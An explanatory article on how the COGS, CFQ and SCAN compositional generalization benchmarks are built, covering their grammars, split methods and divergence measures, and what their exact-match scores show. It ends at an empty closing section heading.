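# Compositional generalization splits: how COGS and CFQ are built and what their exact-match scores show

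## What a compositional split is meant to test

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that a learner has already seen separately. Researchers in natural language processing measure it with datasets designed so that the training and test examples share words and constructions, but certain combinations of them occur only in the test examples. Two standard datasets of this kind are COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020) and CFQ, which was built at Google and presented in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019). Both pair English sentences with formal representations of their meaning.

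In COGS, for example, the training set uses the noun "hedgehog" as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but never as an object, although many other nouns appear in both positions. After training, the model has to produce the meaning of "The baby liked the hedgehog". An English speaker would find this easy, but for a model whose only exposure to English is the training sentences, the result depends on whether what it learned about "hedgehog" applies in other positions or only when the word is a subject.

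### Compositionality and systematicity

According to the principle of compositionality, what a phrase or sentence means depends entirely on what its parts mean and how they are put together. Most current work in semantics presupposes this principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004). *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) restates the precise form that Richard Montague gave it in 1970. If a syntactic rule F joins two expressions α and β into a larger one, γ = F(α, β), then a compositional language has a matching semantic rule G that computes the meaning of γ from the meanings of the two parts, γ′ = G(α′, β′). G does not depend on the sentences in which α or β appeared before, so a rule that combines "liked" with "the cake" works just as well on "the hedgehog".

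The principle alone does not determine which rules a language has. Kim (2022), in *Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrates this with an idiom. If a learner knows that "The victim kicked the bucket" means that the victim died, the right reading of "The suspect kicked the bucket" depends on whether the grammar has a special rule for that phrase. A benchmark needs a stated grammar to have a single compositional answer, which is one reason the examples in COGS and CFQ are generated from explicit rules.

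In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) called people's linguistic capacities systematic because the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A traveller memorizing a phrase book, by contrast, can learn one line without understanding the next, but nobody knows their native language that way. Systematicity is what one would predict if sentences have constituents, but it would be unexplained if every sentence were an unanalysed whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same argument about thoughts and concluded that the mind is not, at the psychological level, a connectionist network (a web of simple units whose connections adjust to statistical regularities in experience), though they allowed that such a network might implement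 a symbol-processing machine.

The extent of systematicity is disputed. Someone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not understand "within a watch". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against the sweeping version of the claim. Large language models raise another doubt, because they handle new sentences fluently. If they do so without anything like a compositional semantics, then such fluency is weak evidence for one. Moisio and colleagues accordingly distinguish compositional behaviour, which scores on COGS and CFQ measure, from compositional representations inside a model.

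### The task and the models

Semantic parsing is the task of turning a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, its logical form. In COGS the logical form of "A cat smiled" is `cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)`: there is a cat, and it is the agent of a smiling event. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. In the logical form of the training sentence "A hedgehog ate the cake", the hedgehog has the number 1 and is the agent of the eating event, written `eat.agent(x_2, x_1)`, while the cake has the number 4 and is the theme, the thing eaten. A star marks a noun that comes with "the". For "The baby liked the hedgehog" the model has to write

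`*baby(x_1); *hedgehog(x_4); like.agent(x_2, x_1) AND like.theme(x_2, x_4)`

so the hedgehog is now the theme of the event, the thing liked, and carries the number 4. In CFQ the logical form is a database query in the language SPARQL. The usual score for both datasets is exact match, the share of outputs identical to the reference, symbol for symbol.

Most models in this literature are sequence-to-sequence models. An encoder converts the input sentence into numerical vectors, and a decoder writes the output one symbol at a time, based on the input and the symbols already written. In a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, the encoder reads the sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer relates all the words to one another directly. Neither design includes a rule for combining meanings. Kim and Linzen contrast them with rule-based parsers, which generalize compositionally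 by design. In a neural network, this ability has to come from learning, inductive biases (built-in leanings towards some generalizations over others), or both.

Kim and Linzen trained their models from scratch, starting with random weights and using only the COGS training set, so they knew exactly which combinations were new to the models. A pretrained model has already processed a large body of general text, in which hedgehogs have surely been the object of many verbs, so a withheld combination may not be new to it. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples, can also produce models that give different answers. Kim and Linzen ran every experiment with five seeds.

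### Why a random test set is not enough

The usual way to test a machine-learning model is to shuffle the data and set some of it aside as a test set. The test set is then in-distribution, meaning that its examples come from the same source as the training examples. In Kim's example, the training set includes "A hedgehog ate the cake", "Alex danced" and "The butterfly saw a flower". The test sentence "Alex saw the cake" is new, but each of its parts has already appeared in the same position. A model could get it right by applying a rule for subjects, verbs and objects, or by interpolation, which means patching together an answer from the most similar training sentences, and it would get the same score either way.

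"Alex saw a hedgehog" is different, because no training sentence has a hedgehog in that position. Kim explains the logic with an invented noun. Suppose a learner knows what four sentences mean: "The suspect kicked the victim", "The suspect kicked the man", "The thief kicked the victim", and "The man kicked the crog". A learner with the rule that the first noun names the kicker will take "The crog kicked the victim" to mean that the crog did it. But the four sentences are also compatible with a rule that any sentence containing "crog" means that the man kicked the crog, or with a habit of falling back on the most frequent kicker, the suspect. These learners would each interpret the withheld sentence differently, so it can tell them apart, while more test sentences about suspects and thieves would not.

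Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, write the requirements down formally. Let P be the set of primitives (words and their meanings), R the set of rules for combining them, and C the set of combinations, each a choice of primitives together with a rule. A compositional test then satisfies

C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train.

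In an ideal compositional split, no combination appears in both training and test, but every primitive and rule in the test appears in training. The first condition makes the test hard to pass by recall, and the second is meant to keep it answerable. Real datasets meet this ideal to varying degrees, partly because what counts as one combination is a matter of choice. Keysers and colleagues replace the ban on shared combinations with a measure, from 0 to 1, of how differently combinations are distributed in training and test. A random split of CFQ scores 0.

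Test examples that contain withheld combinations make up an out-of-distribution test set, called the generalization set in COGS. The same model can score very differently on in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. Kim and Linzen found mean accuracies of 96 to 99 percent on the in-distribution test set of COGS and 16 to 35 percent on its generalization set.

### SCAN, the first modern instance

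The approach took its current form with SCAN, a dataset of navigation commands. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced it in *Generalization without Systematicity* to extend the old debate about systematicity to modern sequence-to-sequence networks. Each input is a command in a tiny fragment of English, and the output is the sequence of actions that carries it out. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Commands can be joined with "and" or "after" and modified with "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice" and "thrice". The grammar has no recursion, so it generates a finite set of 20,910 commands, using 13 input words and 6 output actions.

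Lake and Baroni trained 180 recurrent network configurations, nearly always five times each, on several splits of these commands. The table gives the average accuracy of the best configuration for each split and of the configuration that did best overall.

| Split | Training set | Test set | Best for this split | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | the other 20% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
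| Length | 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" alone, and all commands with other verbs | longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "Jump" | "jump" alone, and all commands with other verbs | longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The networks did very well on the random split, but it only required them to recombine familiar chunks. For example, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" never occurs in training, but each of its halves occurs there 83 times in other commands. The networks did generalize from little data. When Lake and Baroni trained on only 2 percent of the commands, the network still got about 54 percent of the rest right, and with 4 percent it got about 93 percent right. But even in the 2 percent condition, every simple command (one without "and" or "after")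 in the test set also occurred in the training set, eight times on average.

In the "jump" split, the network is trained on "jump" only by itself, in about a tenth of all training presentations, and on "run", "walk" and "look" in every kind of longer command. It then has to carry out longer "jump" commands, such as "jump twice". In the run that Lake and Baroni examined in detail, it got only two of these right. They traced the failure to the network's internal vectors. The vector for "run" lay close to those for "look" and "walk" (cosine similarities of .73 and .65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run" at only .15, so what the network had learned about the familiar verbs did not carry over. Adding longer "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy gradually, to 38.3 percent with 8 of them and 88.4 percent with 32, whereas a learner that had acquired a rule for "twice" would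 not need that many examples for each new verb.

"Turn left" was much easier because its action, LTURN, also appears in the output for commands such as "walk left", so the network had plenty of evidence about how to use it. The two splits nominally withhold the same kind of combination, and the difference in score, about 90 points, comes from what else was in the training data. Even a score of 90 percent does not show that the network had learned the rule. It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", which is hard to reconcile with any understanding of "and".

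A low score on the length split reflects difficulty with both long outputs and a template the network never saw in training. Supplying the correct output length raised the best network's score from 20.8 to 60.2 percent, so part of the trouble was stopping too early. But commands such as "walk around left thrice" need 24 actions by themselves, which is over the training limit, so the whole template is missing from the training set. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) puts that template's share of the test set at about 80 percent.

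Lake and Baroni considered the objection that all of this only confirms a textbook principle, that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They answered that the two sets differ only on the surface. For a learner that has extracted the rule translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x), "jump twice" just has a new value of x, and the distributions look much alike. This explains persuasively how a rule would help, but it does not establish that a network without the rule has failed to learn something the training data required. The same question arises with COGS.

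These scores are now out of date, as later models have solved several of the splits. Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, found that training on 50 other verbs let a Transformer generalize almost perfectly to the original test set, provided they then froze its encoder and decoder. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that large language models solve SCAN from a handful of demonstrations, some of which show how to break a long command into short ones. Results still depend on the method, as Fu and Liu fine-tuned two pretrained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and got only 12 to 23 percent on the length split.

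Success on SCAN also proved hard to interpret. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) showed that models that do well on SCAN do not necessarily do well on the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. SCAN's language is also very small and cannot express who did what to whom, so it cannot be used to test the hedgehog problem. Kim and Linzen designed COGS to cover that part of English grammar.

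## How COGS is built

Kim and Linzen used a program to generate COGS, the Compositional Generalization Challenge based on Semantic Interpretation. They wrote a grammar for a fragment of English, drew sentences from it at random, and translated each one into a logical form by fixed rules. The grammar let them fully control which combinations appear in training and include constructions that are rare in natural text.

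### The grammar and its vocabulary

The grammar is a probabilistic context-free grammar, a list of rewriting rules with a probability for each. One rule expands a noun phrase into a determiner and a noun, and another expands a verb phrase into a verb and a noun phrase. The program keeps expanding until only words remain. *Compositional Program Generation for Few-Shot Systematic Generalization* (2023) gives a compact version of the rules. The determiners are "the" and "a", the prepositions that can modify a noun are "on", "in" and "beside", and there are no adjectives, pronouns or negations. Only two rules are recursive, meaning they can apply again inside their own output. A noun phrase can contain a prepositional phrase with another noun phrase inside it ("the cake on the plate"), and a verb such as "said" can take "that" followed by a new sentence. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional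 Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, needed only 21 sentences to cover every rule.

The original grammar has much finer categories. Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, mention one for animate noun phrases that are direct objects and have no prepositional phrase. Such categories let the program put modified noun phrases in object position and keep them out of subject position.

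The vocabulary has 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs. Kim and Linzen took the common nouns from an inventory of young children's vocabulary and from the British National Corpus, and the names from the most popular American baby names of 2019. The verbs fall into types by what they combine with. "Eat" can drop its object, unlike "find", while "give" takes a recipient, "say" takes a clause, and "try" takes an infinitive. "Freeze" and "sleep" can both occur with just a subject, but the subject of "freeze" undergoes the event and the subject of "sleep" performs it.

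Each sentence pattern has a probability of about 5 percent, except patterns with an embedded clause, which have about 8 percent to match their share of natural text. Within each class of nouns or verbs, a word's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, so that at least the most common words appear in every pattern that allows them. Kim and Linzen cite an analysis of five English corpora in which the sentence types in their grammar make up 70 to 80 percent of sentences. That figure counts broad types such as "simple transitive" and "passive", so it includes sentences the grammar cannot generate, such as transitive sentences with an adjective or a pronoun.

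### From sentence to formula

The grammar's rules carry labels for semantic class, so every sentence has exactly one interpretation. Kim and Linzen produced the formulas with existing software by Reddy and colleagues (2017) and then changed the notation in several ways. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, describe the resulting conventions, under which "Noah found the rose beside a bed" becomes the following formula, with spaces between the symbols as in the data files:

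`* rose ( x _ 3 ) ; find . agent ( x _ 1 , Noah ) AND find . theme ( x _ 1 , x _ 3 ) AND rose . nmod . beside ( x _ 3 , x _ 6 ) AND bed ( x _ 6 )`

Variables are numbered by word position, so the finding event is x_1, the rose is x_3 and the bed is x_6. The name "Noah" appears as itself, without a variable. `* rose ( x _ 3 )` introduces the rose, and the next two clauses make Noah the agent of the finding and x_3 its theme. In `rose . nmod . beside ( x _ 3 , x _ 6 )`, "nmod" is short for nominal modifier, and the clause places the rose beside x_6. The last clause identifies x_6 as a bed. The notation leaves out "there is" for the event and the bed, so the reader has to supply it.

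Clauses with an asterisk come first, each followed by a semicolon. Kim and Linzen did not join them to the rest with AND because a phrase like "the rose" refers to a particular thing, whereas the other clauses are statements that can be true or false. The remaining clauses appear in order of their variable numbers, which is why `bed ( x _ 6 )` comes last. Since `x`, `_` and `3` count as separate symbols, this seven-word sentence requires 53 symbols in the right order.

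Naming variables by position meant that Kim and Linzen did not have to choose more and more arbitrary names as sentences grew. It also makes the formula depend on the wording of the sentence. The copy of COGS on Hugging Face includes the training sentence "A rose was helped by a dog". In its formula, the rose is x_1, the helping is x_3 and the dog is x_6, and the theme clause comes before the agent clause. "A dog helped a rose" describes the same event but gets a different formula, in which the dog is x_1, the helping is x_2 and the rose is x_4, and the agent clause comes first.

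### Assembling the training and test sets

Kim and Linzen drew 30,000 distinct sentences from the grammar, leaving out any that repeat a noun, such as "The cat saw a cat". They put 24,000 in the training set, 3,000 in a development set for monitoring training, and 3,000 in the in-distribution test set.

The training set also includes 140 added lines that each give the meaning of an isolated word, 80 for verbs and 60 for nouns. A name translates as itself, while a common noun becomes a function, so "shark" would be `LAMBDA a . shark ( a )`, which becomes a statement once something replaces `a`. Another 15 additions are exposure examples, each introducing a word whose other uses are absent from training. "A hedgehog ate the cake" is the exposure example for "hedgehog". These additions bring the training set to 24,155 examples.

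Kim and Linzen wrote a separate probabilistic grammar for each of the generalization set's 21 cases. The grammar for the hedgehog case, for instance, generates only sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. They drew 1,000 sentences per case, or 21,000 in all. All the cases share one training set, so a model has to make all 21 generalizations at once.

Kim and Linzen did not try to match the frequencies of individual words between training and testing. For example, "hedgehog" has one exposure example in training but occurs in at least 1,000 generalization sentences. Bruns notes that two nouns, "monastery" and "gardner", are missing from the training file, an error that affects 22 generalization sentences, or about 0.1 percent.

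### The 21 cases

The cases belong to five families. The table gives one example from each, some of them slightly simplified.

| Family | Cases | Training | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar word in a new grammatical role | 9 | Henry liked a cockroach. | The cockroach ate the bat. |
| Modified phrase in a new grammatical role | 1 | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
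| Deeper nesting | 2 | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |
| Verb in an alternative construction | 6 | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| Noun with a new class of verb | 3 | A cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. |

Four of the nine role cases move a noun from subject to object or from object to subject, two with common nouns and two with names. In another four, a noun appears in training only as an isolated word, such as "shark" or "Paula", and the model has to use it as a subject or an object. In the ninth, a verb appears in training only as an isolated word, and the model has to use it as an infinitive. The new position may also be inside an embedded clause, as in "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog". Kim and Linzen cite Tomasello and Olguin (1993) as evidence that children as young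 as 20 months can use a noun in a role they have not heard it in.

The argument for the modifier case is similar. Children are unlikely to hear a modified noun phrase in every position where one can occur, but they still learn a general rule that a noun phrase can take a prepositional phrase. COGS withholds every modified subject from training, and Kim and Linzen concede that this may be harder than what children face.

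Two cases test deeper nesting, one with prepositional phrases and the other with clauses. Both use depths of 0 to 2 in the training set and 3 to 12 in the generalization set. A training sentence in the copy on Hugging Face, "Alexander liked that Noah noticed that the drink was liked", has a clause depth of 2. Its formula links each verb to the one in the clause below it, so `like . ccomp ( x _ 1 , x _ 4 )` means that what Alexander liked was the noticing. A sentence of depth 3 needs one more such link. Kim and Linzen motivate these cases with the idea that people can build unlimited expressions from finite means, and they cite evidence that people understand three to five levels of nesting and sometimes use that many.

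The verb cases use regular pairs of constructions in English. A model trained on "bless" only in the active has to interpret it in the passive, and another case tests the reverse. The model also has to interpret "The giraffe baked a cake" after training on "Emily baked", and "Liam shattered the jigsaw" after "The glass shattered". The last two cases test the change between "Jane shipped the cake to John" and "Jane shipped John the cake", one in each direction. Kim and Linzen chose alternations that people extend to invented verbs in experiments. They give the example that anyone who learns that "I floosed the cat" means "I fed the cat twice" will immediately understand "The cat was floosed".

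In the verb-class cases, word order doesn't determine the subject's role. "The cobra froze" and "The cobra smiled" have the same word order, but the cobra is the theme of "froze" and the agent of "smiled". The training set has "cobra" only as an agent, and it has "froze" with other subjects. To output `freeze . theme ( x _ 2 , x _ 1 )`, the model has to use the role that the verb assigns rather than the role the noun had in training.

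Kim and Linzen classify the modifier case and the two nesting cases as structural generalization because the sentence structure itself is new. The other 18 cases are lexical. They put a familiar word into a structure that the training set contains only with other words. The 15 exposure examples introduce the words for these lexical cases, with "shark", "Paula" and "hippo" each serving two cases. All 1,000 sentences of a lexical case therefore test a single noun or verb, chosen at random and introduced by one example. They measure a model's accuracy on "hedgehog" precisely, for example, but don't show how accurate it would have been on a different noun.

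Kim and Linzen justify using one exposure example by citing evidence that people need few examples to learn a word. Brooks and Tomasello (1999) found that children aged 2 years and 11 months could produce the passive of an invented verb after eight distinct exposures to it, all in the active. Work by Borovsky and colleagues (2010, 2012) suggests that people can learn a word's meaning from one use in context. These findings are only loosely comparable to COGS, because the children had eight exposures rather than one and almost three years' experience of English, and learning a word's meaning is different from learning where it can appear in a sentence.

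### Admitted simplifications

Speakers also learn which verbs a pattern doesn't apply to. "Give" allows both orders of its objects, but "donate" allows only "Emma donated the book to the museum", not "Emma donated the museum the book". COGS includes only verbs to which the pattern applies, so a model's score would not drop if it extended the pattern to every English verb. Kim and Linzen left such limits to future work because they depend on many factors, including sound, animacy and definiteness.

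The grammar also removes an ambiguity in how prepositional phrases attach. In "The cat ate the cookie on the mat beside the table", the phrase "beside the table" could describe the mat, the cookie or the place where the cat ate. In COGS, such a phrase always modifies the noun immediately before it. This is a convention of the dataset that a model has to learn from the training examples, and the other readings are also valid English.

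The grammar puts few limits on which words can appear together. It requires animate subjects for some verbs, but it does not require the object of "eat" to be edible. Kim and Linzen expect that the resulting odd sentences will not harm a model that starts from random weights, since it has not already learned what people eat, but they warn that a model pretrained on real text might have trouble with them.

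Sentences with more than five levels of nesting are rare and hard for people to follow, but Kim and Linzen still count a failure at depth 12 as a flaw in the model. They cite Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is knowledge of the grammar, and performance, which also depends on things like memory. A sentence at depth 12 is still grammatical, and the networks don't have the memory limits that make it hard for people. This argument assumes that models should be judged against English grammar rather than human behaviour, but this makes little difference to the original results, because none of the three models got more than 3 percent right even at depths 3 to 5.

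The nested sentences also do not require a recursive mechanism. Kim and Linzen point out that a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and no stack to keep track of open phrases, could handle them. Bruns showed something similar with a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer. The program matches 19 flat sentence patterns, with some extra rules for prepositional phrases and embedded clauses, and never builds a tree. On a version of COGS with the same sentences but somewhat different formulas, it was correct on all in-distribution test sentences, all sentences in the two nesting cases, and 92 percent of those in the modifier case. A high score on COGS is therefore weak evidence that a model represents sentences as trees.

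### The first results and the second training set

Kim and Linzen trained a small Transformer and two LSTMs, one that reads the sentence from left to right and one that reads it in both directions. Each model had a two-layer encoder, a two-layer decoder and about 10 million parameters (adjustable weights). They also made a second training set with 100 exposure examples per word instead of one. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs.

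| Model | Test set, 1 exposure | Generalization set, 1 exposure | Test set, 100 exposures | Generalization set, 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 35% | 94% | 63% |
| LSTM, one direction | 99% | 32% | 100% | 54% |
| LSTM, both directions | 99% | 16% | 99% | 50% |

With one exposure example, the generalization scores varied a lot between runs, and a Transformer with about five times as many parameters did no better on average.

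These scores are from 2020, and later systems have scored far higher. Fu and Liu's fine-tuned language models reached 81 to 84 percent. Methods with more built-in structure have nearly solved the dataset. *Compositional Program Generation for Few-Shot Systematic Generalization* reports 100 percent after training on 22 sentences, though its system is given the grammar and a dictionary in advance.

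The second training set has 39,500 examples. "Hedgehog", for instance, now occurs as a subject in 100 different sentences. The total equals 24,000 plus 100 times 155, so the 140 isolated word meanings must also occur 100 times each, and their extra lines can only be repetitions. The extra examples raised the Transformer's accuracy on "hedgehog" as an object from 31 to 86 percent, but accuracy on the structural cases, which do not depend on exposure examples, stayed at or near zero. So a good part of the original failure came from the difficulty of learning about a word from one example among 24,155, which is a different problem from recombining words the model already knows well.

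The choice of training set can reverse a comparison between models. Weißenhorn and colleagues tested BART, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model, against the AM parser, which assigns each word a fragment of meaning and then predicts how the fragments fit together. With one exposure example, BART scored 77.5 percent on the generalization set and the AM parser, without pretrained word vectors, scored 59.9. With 100, BART scored 82.7 and the AM parser 91.1. When trained on the smaller set, the parser typically got the structure of the formula right but inserted a related but wrong word, such as "Emma" for "Charlie".

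Published tables sometimes mix scores from different versions of the training set. Wu and colleagues list Kim and Linzen's Transformer at 63 percent, its score with 100 exposure examples, in the same column as a model by Csordás and colleagues (2021) that scored 81 percent after training on the standard set. The original Transformer scored 35 percent with the standard set, so the improvement on equal data was 46 points, rather than the 18-point difference in the table.

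The generalization set has more than one version. In September 2022, Kim and Linzen corrected 50 formulas in the modifier case. For sentences like "The researcher in a room froze", the old formulas made the researcher the agent of the freezing instead of the theme. On the uncorrected version, a parser that made no mistakes would score 95 percent on that case and lose about 0.2 percentage points overall.

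## How CFQ is built and split

Kim and Linzen chose by hand which combinations to withhold from the COGS training set. Keysers and colleagues wanted a general procedure that would choose them automatically and measure how much the combinations in the training and test sets differ. They built CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) to test this on a large scale. It contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. Each is paired with a SPARQL query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a public database of facts about people, films, companies and other things.

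### Four kinds of rule

A program generated the questions and queries from 443 rules (SCAN needs only 38). Keysers and colleagues tried to write as few rules as possible, so that the questions' variety would come from combining rules. They also made each rule behave the same way wherever it applies. The table shows the four kinds of rule and what each contributes to the question "Who directed M0?", where M0 stands for a film.

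| Kind | Number | What it does | In "Who directed M0?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 211 | Produces words along with a representation of their meaning | "directed" means directing a film |
| Inference | 17 | Simplifies the meaning, whatever the wording | "has the director's role in a directing of M0" becomes "is the director of M0" |
| Resolution | 21 | Turns the meaning into SPARQL | the query opens with `SELECT DISTINCT` |
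| Knowledge | 194 | Supplies facts that other rules rely on | Freebase's name for this relation is `ns:film.director.film` |

The program starts from the symbol for a sentence and picks grammar rules at random until only words and slots for names remain. It then works upwards from the words to build the meaning of the whole, and after each grammar rule it applies every inference rule that fits. Once the sentence is complete, the resolution rules convert its meaning into a query. This last stage involves hardly any choice, because each question has only one possible query apart from the order of the clauses. The program settles that order by sorting the clauses alphabetically and then renumbers the variables. For "Who directed M0?" the rules give

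`SELECT DISTINCT ?x0 WHERE { ?x0 a ns:people.person . ?x0 ns:film.director.film M0 }`

which asks for every `?x0` that is a person and directed M0. A yes/no question gets a query that counts matches instead. "Was M0 a screenwriter" becomes `SELECT count(*) WHERE { M0 a ns:film.writer }`. Sorting gives every question a single reference query, although exact match still marks an equivalent query with its clauses in another order as wrong.

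For each question, the program also records which rules it applied and how they depended on one another. The record is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of points and arrows with no loops. Each point is one application of a rule, and an arrow from one to another means the second could not apply before the first. The program draws these graphs in a standard way, so the same combination of rules looks the same in every question. Keysers and colleagues' method of splitting the data depends on this record. None of the eleven other semantic parsing datasets they compared with CFQ has one.

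The grammar can generate infinitely many questions, so Keysers and colleagues generated a large random sample and selected from it, aiming for as much variety in rule combinations as possible and a roughly equal number of questions at each level of complexity. They define complexity as the number of rule applications. "What did Commerzbank acquire?" is at level 10 and "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" is at level 20. A level 50 example asks whether a screenwriter's parent performed four different jobs on five different films. The questions use active and passive verbs, subordinate clauses, possessives, adjectives, and lists of nouns or verbs joined by "and", but not negations, comparatives or quantifiers.

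### Grounding in Freebase

At this stage the questions still have empty slots where names should go. The program fills them by running the query on Freebase to find combinations of people, films and companies that satisfy it. If there are none, it discards the question as unnatural. Otherwise it picks one combination at random. For a yes/no question, it also makes a version with the answer "no", usually by mixing in names from another combination, and then keeps one of the two versions at random so that the answer can't be predicted from the question's structure. The dataset has 65,092 questions with the answer "yes", 65,479 with the answer "no", and about 109,000 that ask who, what or which.

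The filter's quality depends on the accuracy of Freebase. Keysers and colleagues report that 502 entities in Freebase are each both the spouse and the parent of somebody else, so CFQ includes the question "Did Wallace Stevens influence Levi Seeley's spouse and parent?" They also wrote rules to remove questions that are satisfiable but odd, such as one about a female person whose gender is female.

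For semantic parsing, Keysers and colleagues then replaced the names with placeholders (M0, M1 and so on) in both the question and the query, so that a model does not also have to recognize names and copy Freebase's identifiers. For this task, the grounding therefore mainly affects which questions are in the dataset.

The program fills each question pattern with names at most once, so all 239,357 questions remain distinct when the names are removed. The questions share 228,149 distinct queries, but only 123,262 remain distinct without names, and 34,921 if relations such as "directed" are also blanked out. Even a random split of CFQ therefore never has the same anonymized question in both training and test, but about 73 percent of the query patterns in its test set also occur in training.

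### Atoms and compounds

In CFQ, an atom is a single rule, and a compound is a part of a rule graph, made up of some rules and the arrows between them. Roughly, "who" and "directed" are atoms of "Who directed M0?", and "who directed" is a compound. Because the graphs cover every step from the words to the SPARQL query, a compound can also include rules that shape the query.

A rule graph has a great many parts, and they overlap. Suppose that a small compound occurs only inside one particular larger compound. Counting both would count the same thing twice. Keysers and colleagues therefore give each compound G a weight in each question where it occurs:

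w(G) = max over occurrences g of G [ 1 − max over larger compounds G′ containing g of P(G′ | G) ]

P(G′ | G) is the share of G's occurrences in the whole dataset in which G is part of G′. If G is part of the same larger compound 60 percent of the time, and of no other compound more often, its weight is 0.4. The weight is 0 if G is always part of the same larger compound, and close to 1 if G appears in many different contexts. When G occurs more than once in a question, the highest weight counts. To keep the calculation practical, Keysers and colleagues took a large sample of the possible compounds and kept those with the highest total weight.

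### Atom divergence and compound divergence

The next step is to compare how often each atom and each compound occurs in training and in testing. Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient, a measure of the overlap between two probability distributions:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

Here P is the training distribution, Q is the test distribution, and p_k and q_k are the shares of item k in each. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives the two divergences:

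D_A = 1 − C_0.5, computed over atoms

D_C = 1 − C_0.1, computed over weighted compounds

With α = 0.5, the training and test sets count equally, so D_A is small only if each atom is about equally common in both. With α = 0.1, a compound's exact share of the training set matters little as long as the compound occurs there at all.

A small example with four compounds shows the difference. The atoms are "who", "did", "direct" and "produce", and all compounds have the same weight.

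| Compound | First split: training | First split: test | Second split: training | Second split: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who directed | 50% | 15% | 45% | 5% |
| did … produce | 50% | 15% | 45% | 5% |
| did … direct | 0% | 35% | 5% | 45% |
| who produced | 0% | 35% | 5% | 45% |

In both splits, each of the four atoms occurs in exactly half of the training questions and half of the test questions, so D_A = 0. For the first split, the two compounds that are missing from training add nothing to the sum, because 0^0.1 = 0. The other two give

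C_0.1 = 2 × 0.5^0.1 × 0.15^0.9 ≈ 2 × 0.933 × 0.181 ≈ 0.34

so D_C ≈ 0.66. For the second split, all four compounds contribute:

C_0.1 = 2 × 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 + 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9 ≈ 0.125 + 0.722 ≈ 0.85

so D_C ≈ 0.15, even though 90 percent of the test questions use compounds that make up only 10 percent of the training questions. With α = 0.5, the two splits would have had similar compound divergences, 0.45 and 0.40.

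Compounds that are rare in training still count substantially toward the measured similarity between the two sets. A compound that is ten times rarer in training than in testing contributes 79 percent of what it would if the shares were equal, and one that is a hundred times rarer contributes 63 percent. If α were 0, D_C would be exactly the share of the test distribution made up of compounds that never occur in training. In the first split that share is 70 percent, close to the actual D_C of 0.66, so D_C can be read roughly as that share. D_C also depends on which set is used for training. If the training and test sets of the first split were swapped, it would fall to 0.11, since seeing combinations in training that the test does not use doesn't put a model at a disadvantage.

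The idea that a few examples should be enough is a judgement about what a good learner needs, and the networks of the time often needed more. In Lake and Baroni's SCAN experiments, for instance, a network whose training data included eight longer "jump" commands still got most of the others wrong. A split with low compound divergence can therefore still be hard.

### How the algorithm makes a split

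The splitting algorithm takes a dataset, a target for each divergence, and the desired ratio of training to test examples. It starts with empty training and test sets and adds one example at a time to one or the other. At each step it picks the example that keeps D_A and D_C as close as possible to their targets. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice available at each step without planning ahead, so it can get stuck with early choices that turn out badly. To reduce this risk, it can also remove examples at certain steps.

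A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split has the highest D_C the algorithm can reach while keeping D_A at or below 0.02. For CFQ, that was about 0.7, according to a 2020 blog post by Keysers and colleagues. Many different splits reach this value because the algorithm can separate different sets of compounds. It picks the first example and makes some later choices at random, and Keysers and colleagues published three MCD splits made this way. Each has about 96,000 training examples, 12,000 validation examples and 12,000 test examples. The splits leave half of CFQ unused because, in informal trials, this gave the best balance between high divergence and a large training set.

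The limit on D_A allows noticeable differences in atom frequency between training and testing. If there were only two atoms, equally common in training, a 70/30 split in the test set would give a D_A of 0.021. All three MCD splits have a D_A of 0.020, which suggests that the algorithm used all the atom divergence it was allowed in order to raise D_C. In the first MCD split, Keysers and colleagues found that every atom in the test set also occurs in training, at a similar frequency, but most of the compounds they examined occur only in training or only in testing.

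### Length splits and pattern splits

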